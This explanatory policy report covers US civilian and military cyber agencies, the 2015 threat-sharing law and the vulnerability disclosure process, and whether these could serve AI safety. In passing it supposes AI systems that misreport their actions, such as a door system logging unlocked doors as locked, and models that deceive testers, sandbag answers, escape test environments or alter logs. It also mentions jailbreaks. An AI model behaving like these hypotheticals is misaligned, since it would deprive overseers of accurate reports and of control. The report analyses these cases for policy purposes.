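# CISA and Other Civilian Cybersecurity Agencies as Partners for AI Safety

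## Who defends and who attacks in American cyber policy

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the US civilian agency that helps defend federal computer networks and the country's critical infrastructure, such as power plants, hospitals and water systems. Some people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, see CISA and similar agencies in Britain, France and Germany as possible partners inside government. They argue that AI safety needs the attention and authority that national security commands, and that an agency that only defends could provide some of both without joining an arms race. Their argument depends on defense being separate from attack, but American cyber policy only partly separates the two.

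### CISA, the NSA and Cyber Command

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, describes its task as leading "the national effort to understand, manage, and reduce risk" to cyber and physical infrastructure. Congress has given it three missions: cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications. Most of what it helps protect belongs to others, and CISA (2024) lists the operators of wastewater plants, schools, dams, farms and shopping malls among its partners. It assesses their risks, warns them and offers them tools and advice. It can give orders to federal civilian agencies, but private companies are mostly free to ignore it. Michael LoSapio, President Trump's nominee to run the agency, told senators in November 2026 that CISA was one of the country's few truly defensive cybersecurity agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny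 Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*.

The National Security Agency (NSA) both defends and attacks. It is part of the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Its staff intercept foreign communications and make the codes that protect American military communications and weapons. According to NSA's *Mission & Combat Support*, the agency also "enables computer network operations to gain a decisive advantage". NSA's *Mission Is Just The Beginning* lists "Combined defense and offense operations" under cybersecurity, so the agency's cybersecurity work includes offense too. The NSA's best-known hackers worked in Tailored Access Operations, a unit dating from 1997 that breaks into the most difficult foreign targets, sometimes to damage them. The agency dropped the name in 2016 and dispersed the staff. According to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional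 de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), which relies on current and former officials, the NSA's director has recently reassembled the unit, which was due a significant budget increase from October 2026.

The two agencies also differ greatly in size. Infobae puts the NSA's workforce at more than 30,000. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, CISA had 3,732 positions when the White House proposed in its fiscal 2026 budget to cut more than a quarter of them.

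US Cyber Command is the military command for operations in computer networks. Before 2009 the Pentagon had separate task forces for defending its networks and for offensive operations; Cyber Command absorbed both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The officer who leads it also directs the NSA, an arrangement officials call the "dual hat". A 2022 study concluded that two separate leaders would cost more and act less decisively. That study carries less weight than an outside review would, because its sponsors, the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence, are the two officials to whom that officer answers. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could order an outside review.

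General Joshua Rudd has held both posts since the spring of 2026. In his *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) to a Senate committee, he describes a good deal of defensive work by the command. In 2025, its teams went on more than two dozen missions to search foreign governments' networks for intruders, at those governments' invitation. Such missions often lead to the publication of malware samples that help defenders everywhere. He also reports that the command's personnel worked "to integrate cyber effects and intelligence" with a military operation in Venezuela. He names CISA among the partners with which the command shares what it learns, so CISA works in regular contact with people who carry out attacks, though it carries out none itself.

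### Why one government fixes flaws and exploits them

Most of this work, in both defense and attack, concerns mistakes in software. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a system's design, implementation, data handling or operating environment. The definition is meant for AI systems but fits any software.

Suppose a company makes the electronic lock on several million front doors, and the lock opens for anyone who types a wrong code while holding the handle up. That flaw is a vulnerability. Until the company learns of it, it is also a zero-day, because the company has had zero days to fix it, and a burglar who discovers the trick can enter any of those homes. Once the company knows, its engineers write and send out a correction, called a patch, which protects only the households that install it. The flaw will usually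 also be listed in a public catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), under an identifier made up of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, so that the company, the householders and the police know they are discussing the same flaw. Burglars can read the catalog too, and a published patch helps them work out where the weakness was, so the days between a patch's release and its installation are dangerous. IBTimes UK reports that federal agencies must now fix certain particularly dangerous flaws within three days.

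The same operating systems, phones and routers are in use in Virginia, Moscow and Beijing, so governments constantly have to decide whether to disclose the security flaws they find. An intelligence agency can tell the manufacturer, which will then fix the flaw for everyone, including hostile governments. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy, which leaves everyone who uses the product, including hospitals at home, exposed to anyone else who finds it. It has no practical way to fix only friendly computers. The United States decides case by case through a formal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

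AI makes that choice matter more, because a model that can search software for flaws faster than people can will find more to fix and more to exploit. MeriTalk reported that by May 2026 officials were citing Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as evidence that the pace and scale of cyber operations were already changing. Rudd told the Senate that Cyber Command was using AI to improve both "detection" and "exploitation".

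### AI security and AI safety

AI security means protecting AI systems from attackers and protecting everyone else from attackers who use AI. AI safety in its wider sense also includes harms that can occur without an attacker, such as misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

If an apartment building's owner puts an AI system in charge of the doors, the building has a security problem when a burglar talks the system into letting him in, steals the software that runs it, or uses his own AI model to find a flaw in the lock. The building has a different problem if the developers trained the system to keep waiting times short and it learned to leave doors unlocked overnight and record them as locked. The system is then doing something nobody wanted, though no burglar is involved yet, and patching the lock will not fix it.

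Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks. They use a message from Alice to Bob to show that the two need different tools. If the danger is noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a number computed from the message, so that Bob can tell if the message arrived garbled. An eavesdropper who changes the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match, so against her Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

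They also describe how safety and security overlap. A hijacked car is a security failure that can end in a crash, and a model with badly chosen objectives is easier for an attacker to manipulate. Their scheme groups misaligned objectives with noise as unintended failures, but the analogy is weak because a capable, misaligned AI system might recompute the checksum, which noise does not do. The people trying to contain that system would then face something very like the eavesdropper, except that it came from inside.

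Safety researchers call the extreme case loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Misalignment makes this more likely. It would require systems with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. As of February 2026, the report found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level required, and described wide disagreement about how likely such an outcome is. A cyber agency can help limit the opportunities, because strong access controls and well-maintained software restrict AI systems as well as human attackers. These measures don't change an AI system's propensities, which depend on how developers train and test it.

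### Allies and their price

Safety advocates have practical reasons to seek allies among national security officials, who are used to planning for rare disasters. These officials have budgets, secure facilities, intelligence on foreign rivals and access to the president, and they can sometimes get a reluctant company to cooperate. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2025) makes the case for a national security role in response to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for more disclosure by AI developers. The essay welcomes disclosure but argues that it cannot by itself manage systems that may one day exceed human intelligence, and that the government should treat the companies that build them as strategic national assets. The dangers it describes include loss of control and misalignment as well as malicious actors, so the argument appeals to safety advocates'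 own concerns.

Critics of such alliances warn that they may lead to "securitization", which *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes as framing AI as a security issue in a way that justifies exceptional political and regulatory treatment. This can mean strict oversight of dangerous models. It can also mean classification, which keeps outside researchers from checking the government's judgments, and it can put the most capable models in the hands of agencies that want to use them for attacks.

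It can also feed race pressure, the push to develop or deploy AI faster because a rival might do so first. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and safety organizations have used talk of an arms race and of speculative "existential" risks to take over decisions about how much risk is acceptable. It also argues that they have replaced established safety methods with vague ones that make military use easier, and that the result would be a race to the bottom.

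Some of what the critics fear is visible. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank on defense policy, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims at an "AI-first" fighting force and stresses the risks of moving too slowly. Several scholars in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider the possibility that the race between the United States and China is itself the greatest danger. It is harder to show that safety advocates caused any of this. The Pentagon can see the Chinese military adopting AI, and would probably have found its own reasons to hurry without the advocates. It is easier to defend the more modest worry that advocates who present AI as a national security matter cannot choose which officials will act on it or what those officials will do.

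One answer is to choose the partner carefully. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that AI poses real national security risks and that officials are right to take them seriously, but he fears the response will place frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, under the intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. He wants security arrangements that spread power between the intelligence community and civilian agencies, between the executive and Congress, and between government and third parties. CISA is the obvious American candidate for a large part of the civilian share, but the White House can pass it over. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that CISA was absent from the public discussions when the administration promoted the task force in the autumn of 2026.

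### Five questions about a civilian partner

Whether CISA, or an agency like it, can be the partner that safety advocates hope for depends on the answers to five questions.

- Does the agency's mandate exclude offense? LoSapio's "truly defensive" is a nominee's description, and a legal bar would be worth more than a habit. The tone at the top has also shifted. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, wrote in October 2026 that the agency was moving from "passive defense to an aggressive, anticipatory stance", a line that ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026) quotes.

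- Can what people tell the agency reach bodies that attack? A developer who reports an unpatched flaw to CISA has handed over something that an offensive unit would value. Cyber Command makes no secret of wanting information from companies for two purposes: Rudd describes its voluntary exchanges with industry as a way to help firms defend themselves and to improve the command's ability to act against the same intruders.

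- Can it change what AI developers do? An agency without power over private companies has to rely on advice, reputation and the government's weight as a customer. These have sometimes moved software makers. Whether they can move a company in the middle of a race to release its next model is another matter.

- Does its idea of risk include misalignment? Andersen has named three areas of AI security in which CISA will work: securing AI models, using AI for cyber defense, and making sure that organizations understand the governance and data risks of AI. The agency's 2030 strategy even gives it the lead in analysis for securing new technologies "including superintelligence", in the words of Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026). Securing a superintelligence against thieves and saboteurs is a different job from making sure that it does what people intended.

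- Does its case for defense add to race pressure? James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia who wants to restore CISA's staff and budget, told a forum in May 2026 that defenders could "turn the tables" if the country deployed the most advanced models "faster than the attackers can deploy theirs", MeriTalk reported. He was arguing for protection, and his argument was still a reason to hurry.

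## The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, and its use for AI

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 sharing law) largely determines whether a report made to CISA can reach agencies that carry out cyberattacks. The law has the same initials as the agency, which was created three years later. It protects companies that voluntarily warn each other or the government about attacks on computers, which makes it an obvious model for anyone who wants AI developers to share what they know about dangerous systems.

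### Why companies kept quiet, and what the law offers them

Suppose a hospital chain finds that intruders got in through a fake invoice sent to its accounts office. Other hospitals would like to know the sender's address, the fingerprint of the malicious software and the location of the server that controlled it. Before 2015, the chain's lawyers had several reasons to advise against sharing these details, and most of the benefit of sharing them went to other hospitals. Patients might sue over the disclosure. Privacy statutes restricted monitoring and sharing communications, and rivals who exchanged information could face antitrust questions. A regulator might use the report against the chain, or a journalist might obtain it through a public-records request.

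The 2015 law permits companies to share information about cyber threats and protects them when they do. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a company, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", monitor its own systems, defend them, and share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with other companies or the government. The law does not require companies to share this information or to act on what they receive. Congress addressed mandatory reporting separately, in a 2022 law on incidents at critical infrastructure.

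The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) describes a cyber threat indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" any of these:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as odd traffic from someone probing for weaknesses;
- a way to defeat a security control or exploit a vulnerability;
- a vulnerability itself;
- a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in;
- malicious command and control, meaning the remote direction of someone else's machine;
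- the harm that an incident caused or could cause, including a description of stolen information;
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure.

The last item is broad, so its scope depends heavily on the definition of "cybersecurity threat." The law defines this as an action on or through a computer system that could lead to an unauthorized attempt to harm that system or the information it holds. The harm may be to security, confidentiality (who can see the information), integrity (whether it stays intact) or availability (whether people can use it). The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and actions that solely violate a consumer's terms of service or license agreement.

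A defensive measure is anything applied to a system that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability, such as a rule that blocks email from the fake invoice's sender. The definition excludes measures that destroy, substantially harm or break into someone else's system without consent. The hospital chain may block the intruders' server, but this law does not authorize it to break into that server.

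Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows to be personal and not directly related to the threat. It can do this by review or with software. In return it receives several protections, which the U.S. Code sets out:

- Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the law's rules.
- Companies that exchange indicators for cybersecurity purposes do not violate antitrust law by doing so.
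- Agencies must withhold the reports from public-records requests, and the company keeps its legal privileges and trade secrets.
- Regulators may not use the reports to regulate a company's lawful activities or bring enforcement actions against them, though the reports may inform new rules on cybersecurity.

To be shielded from lawsuits, a company that sends an indicator to the government electronically generally has to use the process run by the Department of Homeland Security, a civilian department. The exceptions are follow-up exchanges about an indicator already shared and a regulated company's reports to its own regulator. The president may name a second point of entry, but not the Department of Defense or the NSA.

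### From the hospital to the NSA

The hospital chain can use Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that Homeland Security started in 2016 and CISA now runs. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the department's inspector general, describes how it works. The chain sends its indicators in a standard machine-readable format. CISA's software checks them for personal data and passes anything doubtful to a human reviewer. CISA removes the sender's identity, attaches a score giving its opinion of each indicator, and distributes the indicators to participating companies and agencies in real time.

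In 2024, 18 federal agencies had a direct connection. CISA officials told the inspector general that they regularly share indicators with the FBI and the NSA through automated and manual channels. The NSA also contributes its own indicators.

CISA has little discretion over which agencies receive these reports. The statute requires automatic sharing with all the "appropriate Federal entities", which the U.S. Code (2017) lists as the Departments of Commerce, Defense (which includes the NSA), Energy, Homeland Security, Justice (which includes the FBI) and the Treasury, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The heads of all these bodies must agree to any controls that delay or alter reports in the real-time system, so CISA could not decide alone to keep a report from the military.

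Once the NSA has the indicator, the law limits how the agency may use it. Agencies may use shared information only for a cybersecurity purpose, to identify a threat or its source or a vulnerability, to respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, to protect minors from serious threats, or to pursue certain crimes. These include fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The list does not include breaking into a foreign ministry to read its mail, so an agency that used a flaw from the hospital's report that way would violate the text of the law.

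A counterattack on the hospital's intruders is a harder case. A "cybersecurity purpose" means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a threat or vulnerability, and the definition does not require the protection to stay on the defender's own network. Cyber Command could argue that disabling the intruders' server protects hospitals. It could also cite a clause in the U.S. Code under which the law does not limit the defense secretary's separate authority to respond to malicious cyber activity by foreign powers. Some offensive use is therefore probably lawful if aimed at the attackers.

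The ban on other uses is also hard to enforce. The law calls for audits and for sanctions against officials who misuse information, but an analyst who has read about a flaw cannot forget it, and an outsider would struggle to show that the NSA had not found the same flaw on its own. A developer who reports an unpatched vulnerability through the civilian channel should assume that the military will see it.

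### How much companies shared

Counts of shared indicators rose and fell sharply, as the inspector general's 2025 figures show.

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
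| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

These swings have little to do with how many attacks took place. One federal agency that had contributed about 9 million indicators stopped in 2022. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported a 93 percent fall between 2020 and 2022, which CISA attributed partly to that agency leaving. The recovery came mainly from one cybersecurity company that joined in March 2024 and supplied 83 percent of that year's federal feed and 89 percent of the public one.

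Even the totals probably overstate how much the program shared. The 2024 figure adds the federal and public feeds, which have about 5 million items each and seem to overlap heavily. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) noted that the federal feed for 2017 and 2018 included the indicators sent to private companies. The 2020 peak is also doubtful, because DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) found that CISA could not validate the increase it had claimed for that year.

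Most participants received indicators but contributed none. Two of 188 contributed in 2017, and nine of 252 did in 2018. In those years, nobody at CISA worked on the program full time. When the inspector general asked 17 participants about quality, 11 said that the indicators lacked the context they needed to decide what to do, and some complained of false alarms. A suspicious internet address is of limited use to a hospital that doesn't know who used it, when, or against whom. The 2022 review reported the same complaint about most indicators.

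By 2025 feedback was more positive, but the evidence was limited. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and the ten who replied, all from the private sector, found the service useful. CISA was spending about $1 million a month on it.

The figures cover only one government service, so they don't show whether the law as a whole has failed. The law also protects a bank that warns another bank directly, or a group of utilities that pool reports, and nobody has counted those exchanges. The industry groups now lobbying for renewal are asking for the legal protections, which matter to them whatever happens to CISA's feed.

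### The privacy fight of 2015

Privacy groups and several large technology companies opposed the bill. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said that without adequate privacy protections it would be a surveillance bill by another name. Companies had to remove only personal information they knew to be unrelated to a threat, and opponents objected that a company could share unrelated information simply because it had not checked carefully. They also objected that agencies could use the reports in criminal investigations unrelated to hacking. Automatic delivery of the reports to the Department of Defense worried many people, coming two years after Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance. Homeland Security itself warned in July 2015 that letting companies send reports directly to any agency could weaken privacy protections.

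The bill's sponsors, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, answered that sharing was voluntary, that companies had to remove unrelated personal data, and that the bill limited how the government could use the information. Sharing through Homeland Security met part of that department's objection. Congress set the law to expire after ten years and required inspectors general to review it every two years. The Senate passed its bill by 74 to 21 in October 2015, and President Obama signed the final version in December as part of a spending package.

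The record since then partly supports the sponsors. CISA officials told the inspector general that sharing in 2023 and 2024 had harmed nobody's privacy, and that the agency had received no notices of a failure to remove unrelated personal data. But these were the agency's own answers, and the inspector general's samples tested whether CISA had classified and shared indicators properly, which would reveal little about privacy. Any privacy problems may also have been small because the program had few contributors.

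### Two lapses and a deadline

The law's ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and Congress let it lapse the next day, when a government shutdown began. Congress revived it in November with a temporary spending law, but it lapsed again for a few days at the end of January 2026. Another spending law then extended it to September. On September 2, President Trump signed a stopgap spending bill that included the next extension (International Business Times UK, *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*), which moved the expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

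If the law lapses, companies lose its protection for new reports, so their lawyers have to decide again whether each warning is worth the risk. A clause still protects companies from lawsuits over what they shared while the law was in force. CISA told the inspector general in 2025 that it had no immediate plan to discontinue its threat information feed even if the law expired.

Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee on homeland security, did much to prevent a long renewal. In the autumn of 2025 he objected when colleagues tried to pass one by unanimous consent. He wanted guarantees that CISA would not police speech, because he had accused the agency of pressing social media companies to suppress lawful posts. The sharing law gives CISA no power to do that, and its definition of a threat excludes conduct that the First Amendment protects. Paul objects mostly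 to the agency, but the law's expiry gives him leverage because many senators want to renew it. Supporters of renewal answer that the country needs the law to defend against campaigns such as Salt Typhoon, the Chinese intrusions into telephone companies.

They now hope to get around him by using the annual defense bill. Section 1706 of the House version would renew the law to 2035. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to renew it this way, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on November 2 in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Experts whom the Government Accountability Office consulted for a report on AI and cybersecurity also want a long renewal, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times.

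As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not settled the matter because many Democrats wanted limits on the war with Iran in return for their votes. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits* described talks on a stopgap funding bill that would last into late March. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step toward a combined package, which could include both the stopgap and the defense bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026) reported that Thune thought the text might appear that weekend. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that lawmakers were worried the defense bill might fail for the first time in decades.

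A stopgap that includes the sharing law would probably extend it by a few months, while the defense bill could extend it for nine years. Paul will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January, but any senator can still block a request for unanimous consent.

### Four reports about AI

Suppose an AI developer has four things to report. Someone has stolen its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has them run the model. A researcher has found a new jailbreak, a way to get the model to do what it was trained to refuse. A customer has been using the model in a way that looks malicious. The developer has also found that a model deceived the people testing it.

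The theft fits the law easily because it is an unauthorized effort against the confidentiality of information on a computer system, and the definition of an indicator expressly includes a description of what an intruder took. The developer can share the thief's method, the addresses he used and a description of the files he copied. It would not need to include the weights themselves to describe the theft. The government could use the report to investigate espionage or the theft of trade secrets.

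Whether the law covers a report of a jailbreak depends on what the model's refusal was protecting. The statute defines a security control as one used against unauthorized efforts to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. If the jailbreak makes an AI assistant hand over another customer's files, it defeats a security control and the report qualifies. If it gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal was protecting the public, and the computer system still works as well as it did before. Someone could argue that a model's "integrity" includes behaving as its developer configured it, but the law excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, which describes a good deal of jailbreaking. A cautious lawyer would treat the nerve agent case as not covered by the law.

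Whether the customer's pattern of use is an indicator likewise depends on what he has been asking for. If he has been asking the model to find openings in hospital networks, his requests are evidence of malicious reconnaissance. The developer could share the pattern, and even his identity if it relates directly to the threat. If he has been asking how to make a virus more contagious, no computer system is in danger, so the report is not an indicator. Oddly, agencies may use a shared indicator to prevent a specific threat of death, but a warning about such a threat is not an indicator on that ground alone. The developer can still call the FBI on other legal grounds.

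The deceptive model fits the law's definition of a threat least well. The definition does not mention a human attacker, so a model that broke out of its test environment, or altered the logs that its testers relied on, could plausibly count, since that would be an unauthorized effort against a computer system. But a model that hid its skill at hacking by deliberately answering test questions wrongly would have entered no system and damaged no file. Courts would be unlikely to hold that it had corrupted the integrity of the test results, because on that reading any false statement by a chatbot might become a cybersecurity threat.

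The law does not forbid the developer to share reports that fall outside it. But the developer would lack the guaranteed dismissal of lawsuits, the antitrust exemption and the limits on regulators, and the reports would be safe from public-records requests only if some other exemption applied. The developer would therefore have the least protection when reporting the kind of problem that most concerns people worried about misalignment.

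### Efforts to share information about AI

In January 2025, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which it had set up in 2021 to plan defenses with companies and other agencies. The playbook followed two exercises in 2024 in which officials and company staff rehearsed security incidents involving AI. It sets out what partners might report about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what CISA may do with those reports, from analyzing them to warning others. Participation is voluntary and relies on the protections of the 2015 sharing law. The playbook would be useful to a developer whose model weights had been stolen, but it was not written to handle reports that a model had hidden its abilities.

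In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed a broader agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The last category comes closest to covering the deceptive model, since it concerns what a system can do as well as what an attacker might do to it.

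The 2015 law helps with only part of this agreement. Its antitrust exemption covers indicators, defensive measures and assistance against cybersecurity threats, and it applies between private companies even when no government agency is involved. Two developers may therefore share information about a method for stealing weights, but the exemption does not cover a discussion of their models' ability to help design a pathogen. If they also discuss delaying a release because of that ability, they are discussing when competing products reach the market, which antitrust lawyers generally try to prevent. An agreement to delay might still be lawful, but the companies would have to defend it on ordinary antitrust principles. The agreement also does not give the government a right to see what members share.

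The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies already have such centers, which collect warnings from members and pass them on. Homeland Security would lead the new one, working with the national cyber director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. The center would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It would therefore be a natural place to report stolen model weights and jailbreaks that expose data, and the 2015 law would protect most of the information it handled. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI that the government launched in July 2026, relies on the same law.

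None of these arrangements would give the deceptive model's developer the protections it would have after a burglary. Congress could provide them by adding a second definition to the law, covering evidence that an AI system has evaded its developer's controls or concealed its abilities from testers. That would be easier to justify than a general license to share anything about AI. Developers hold records of what millions of people have typed to their models, often about health, money or their marriages, and the objections raised in 2015 would be stronger against a law that let companies pass those records to the FBI and the NSA. A report on a model's behavior in testing rarely needs to include customers' conversations. If the defense bill renews the law to 2035 without changing its definitions, safety advocates will need another bill to add the new one.

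## How the government decides whether to disclose software flaws

The 2015 sharing law covers what companies tell the government about flaws and attacks. Flaws that the government discovers itself go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests each agency has at stake. Agencies that defend computers and agencies that break into them decide together what to do with discoveries that both could use, so the process is a good test of how much influence the defenders have.

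### Heartbleed and the first charter

The government wrote the first charter for the process in 2010 and kept its existence secret. Agencies then failed to follow it for about three years, according to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that the NSA had reviewed the flaws it found but had not brought them to the National Security Council, where other agencies could have argued for disclosure.

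The process became public in April 2014 because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt traffic. A visitor could send a server a short message, claim it was longer and ask for it back. The server would return the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which might include other people's passwords. The flaw had been in the code since 2012. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known of it for at least two years and had used it to gather intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, denied this. To show that the government would have disclosed so serious a flaw, the office revealed a process "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities", but did not mention that agencies had been ignoring it until recently.

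A lawsuit made the 2010 charter public in 2016. Civil liberties groups objected that only government agencies took part in the decisions and that nobody outside the agencies checked them.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files to let an attacker run programs on a distant machine without a password. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May, somebody used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files, demanded payment and searched for more computers to infect. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries within days, and English hospitals cancelled appointments and diverted ambulances. The United States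 and Britain later blamed North Korea. NotPetya, an even more expensive attack that both governments attributed to the Russian military, used EternalBlue again in June.

Former officials told reporters that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that it had lost control of the tool. If they were right, the NSA began using it while agencies were still neglecting the charter. The government has not said whether the other agencies had a chance to consider the flaw.

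Critics of retention concluded that the NSA had left every Windows user exposed for years to protect a secret it then failed to keep. Defenders answered that a patch had existed for two months before WannaCry, so the victims were those who had not installed it. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a former head of the NSA's Tailored Access Operations unit, argued in a November 2017 blog post that the government needs some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017).

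The point about patches is true but is a weak argument for having kept the flaw secret. If Microsoft had known in 2012, hospitals would have had five years to install the fix instead of two months, and would have replaced many of the vulnerable machines in that time anyway. Joyce's point is harder to answer. Former employees described the intelligence that EternalBlue produced as extraordinary, but the government has published none of it, so outsiders can't weigh its value against the harm the leak caused.

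On November 15, 2017, the White House published a new charter for deciding whether to disclose software flaws. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) attributed the demand for openness largely to the Shadow Brokers. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* (2017) also cited allegations that major attacks had exploited flaws the government had withheld.

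### What happens to a flaw under the 2017 charter

The charter applies to flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. It treats a flaw as publicly known once the maker is aware of it, even if nobody else is. It leaves out careless configuration and the misuse of features that work as designed.

If an NSA analyst finds a flaw of this kind in a popular office router, the procedure runs as follows.

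1. The NSA describes the flaw to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it. The NSA also runs the secretariat, so in this case it is writing to itself.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five business days to say whether the flaw matters to them and whether they agree with the recommendation.
3. If they disagree, the agencies look for a consensus. If they cannot find one, the members of the Equities Review Board vote.
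4. An agency that objects to the result can contest it, which takes the dispute to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the NSA should tell the router's maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year until it chooses disclosure or the flaw becomes public some other way.

If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are already exploiting the flaw, the board has one business day to reconsider. The board can also choose an option between full disclosure and silence, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw, warning only selected organizations, or informing the maker by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain.

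The charter lists considerations under four headings. The defensive ones include how widely people use the product, how badly an attacker could hurt them, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how many users would install a patch. The operational ones include how useful the flaw is for spying, military operations or police work, and whether agencies have another way to get the same result. Under the other two headings, the board must consider the government's relations with industry and with foreign partners. The charter favors disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw, and it says disclosure serves the national interest in the "vast majority" of cases.

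It gives no method for weighing the answers against each other, and some of the answers are guesses. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter that even software makers struggle to judge the risk from their own flaws. Microsoft may know who bought a product directly but not which medical devices and banking machines contain the same code.

The largest exception covers flaws that an agency bought under a nondisclosure agreement or received from a foreign government on similar terms. Agencies do not have to submit these flaws, but they must report them to the board's chair, and the other members learn how many each agency has excluded. Sellers usually ask for a nondisclosure agreement so that they can sell the same flaw to other customers. The exception therefore covers some of the flaws that defenders would most want to fix, because these are the most likely to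 be known to several parties already.

### The defenders' votes

Ten departments and agencies have seats on the board.

| Role | Members |
|---|---|
| Break into computer systems, or oversee agencies that do | Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA, Justice (including the FBI), Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
| Defend civilian systems as a main task | Homeland Security |
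| Civilian bodies with other interests | Commerce, Energy, State, Treasury, Office of Management and Budget |

This grouping is rough because the Defense Department also represents the NSA staff who protect military networks, and Homeland Security also represents the Secret Service, which investigates financial crime. The charter is a year older than CISA, but it names a Homeland Security cyber center that CISA has since absorbed.

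If each member has one vote, a majority is six. The four offensive bodies can reach it with any two civilian departments, while Homeland Security needs all five of the other civilian departments. Those departments have reasons to side with Homeland Security, since the Treasury worries about banks and the Energy Department about the power grid. But they work with the intelligence agencies every day and may find it hard to challenge a classified claim about a flaw's value.

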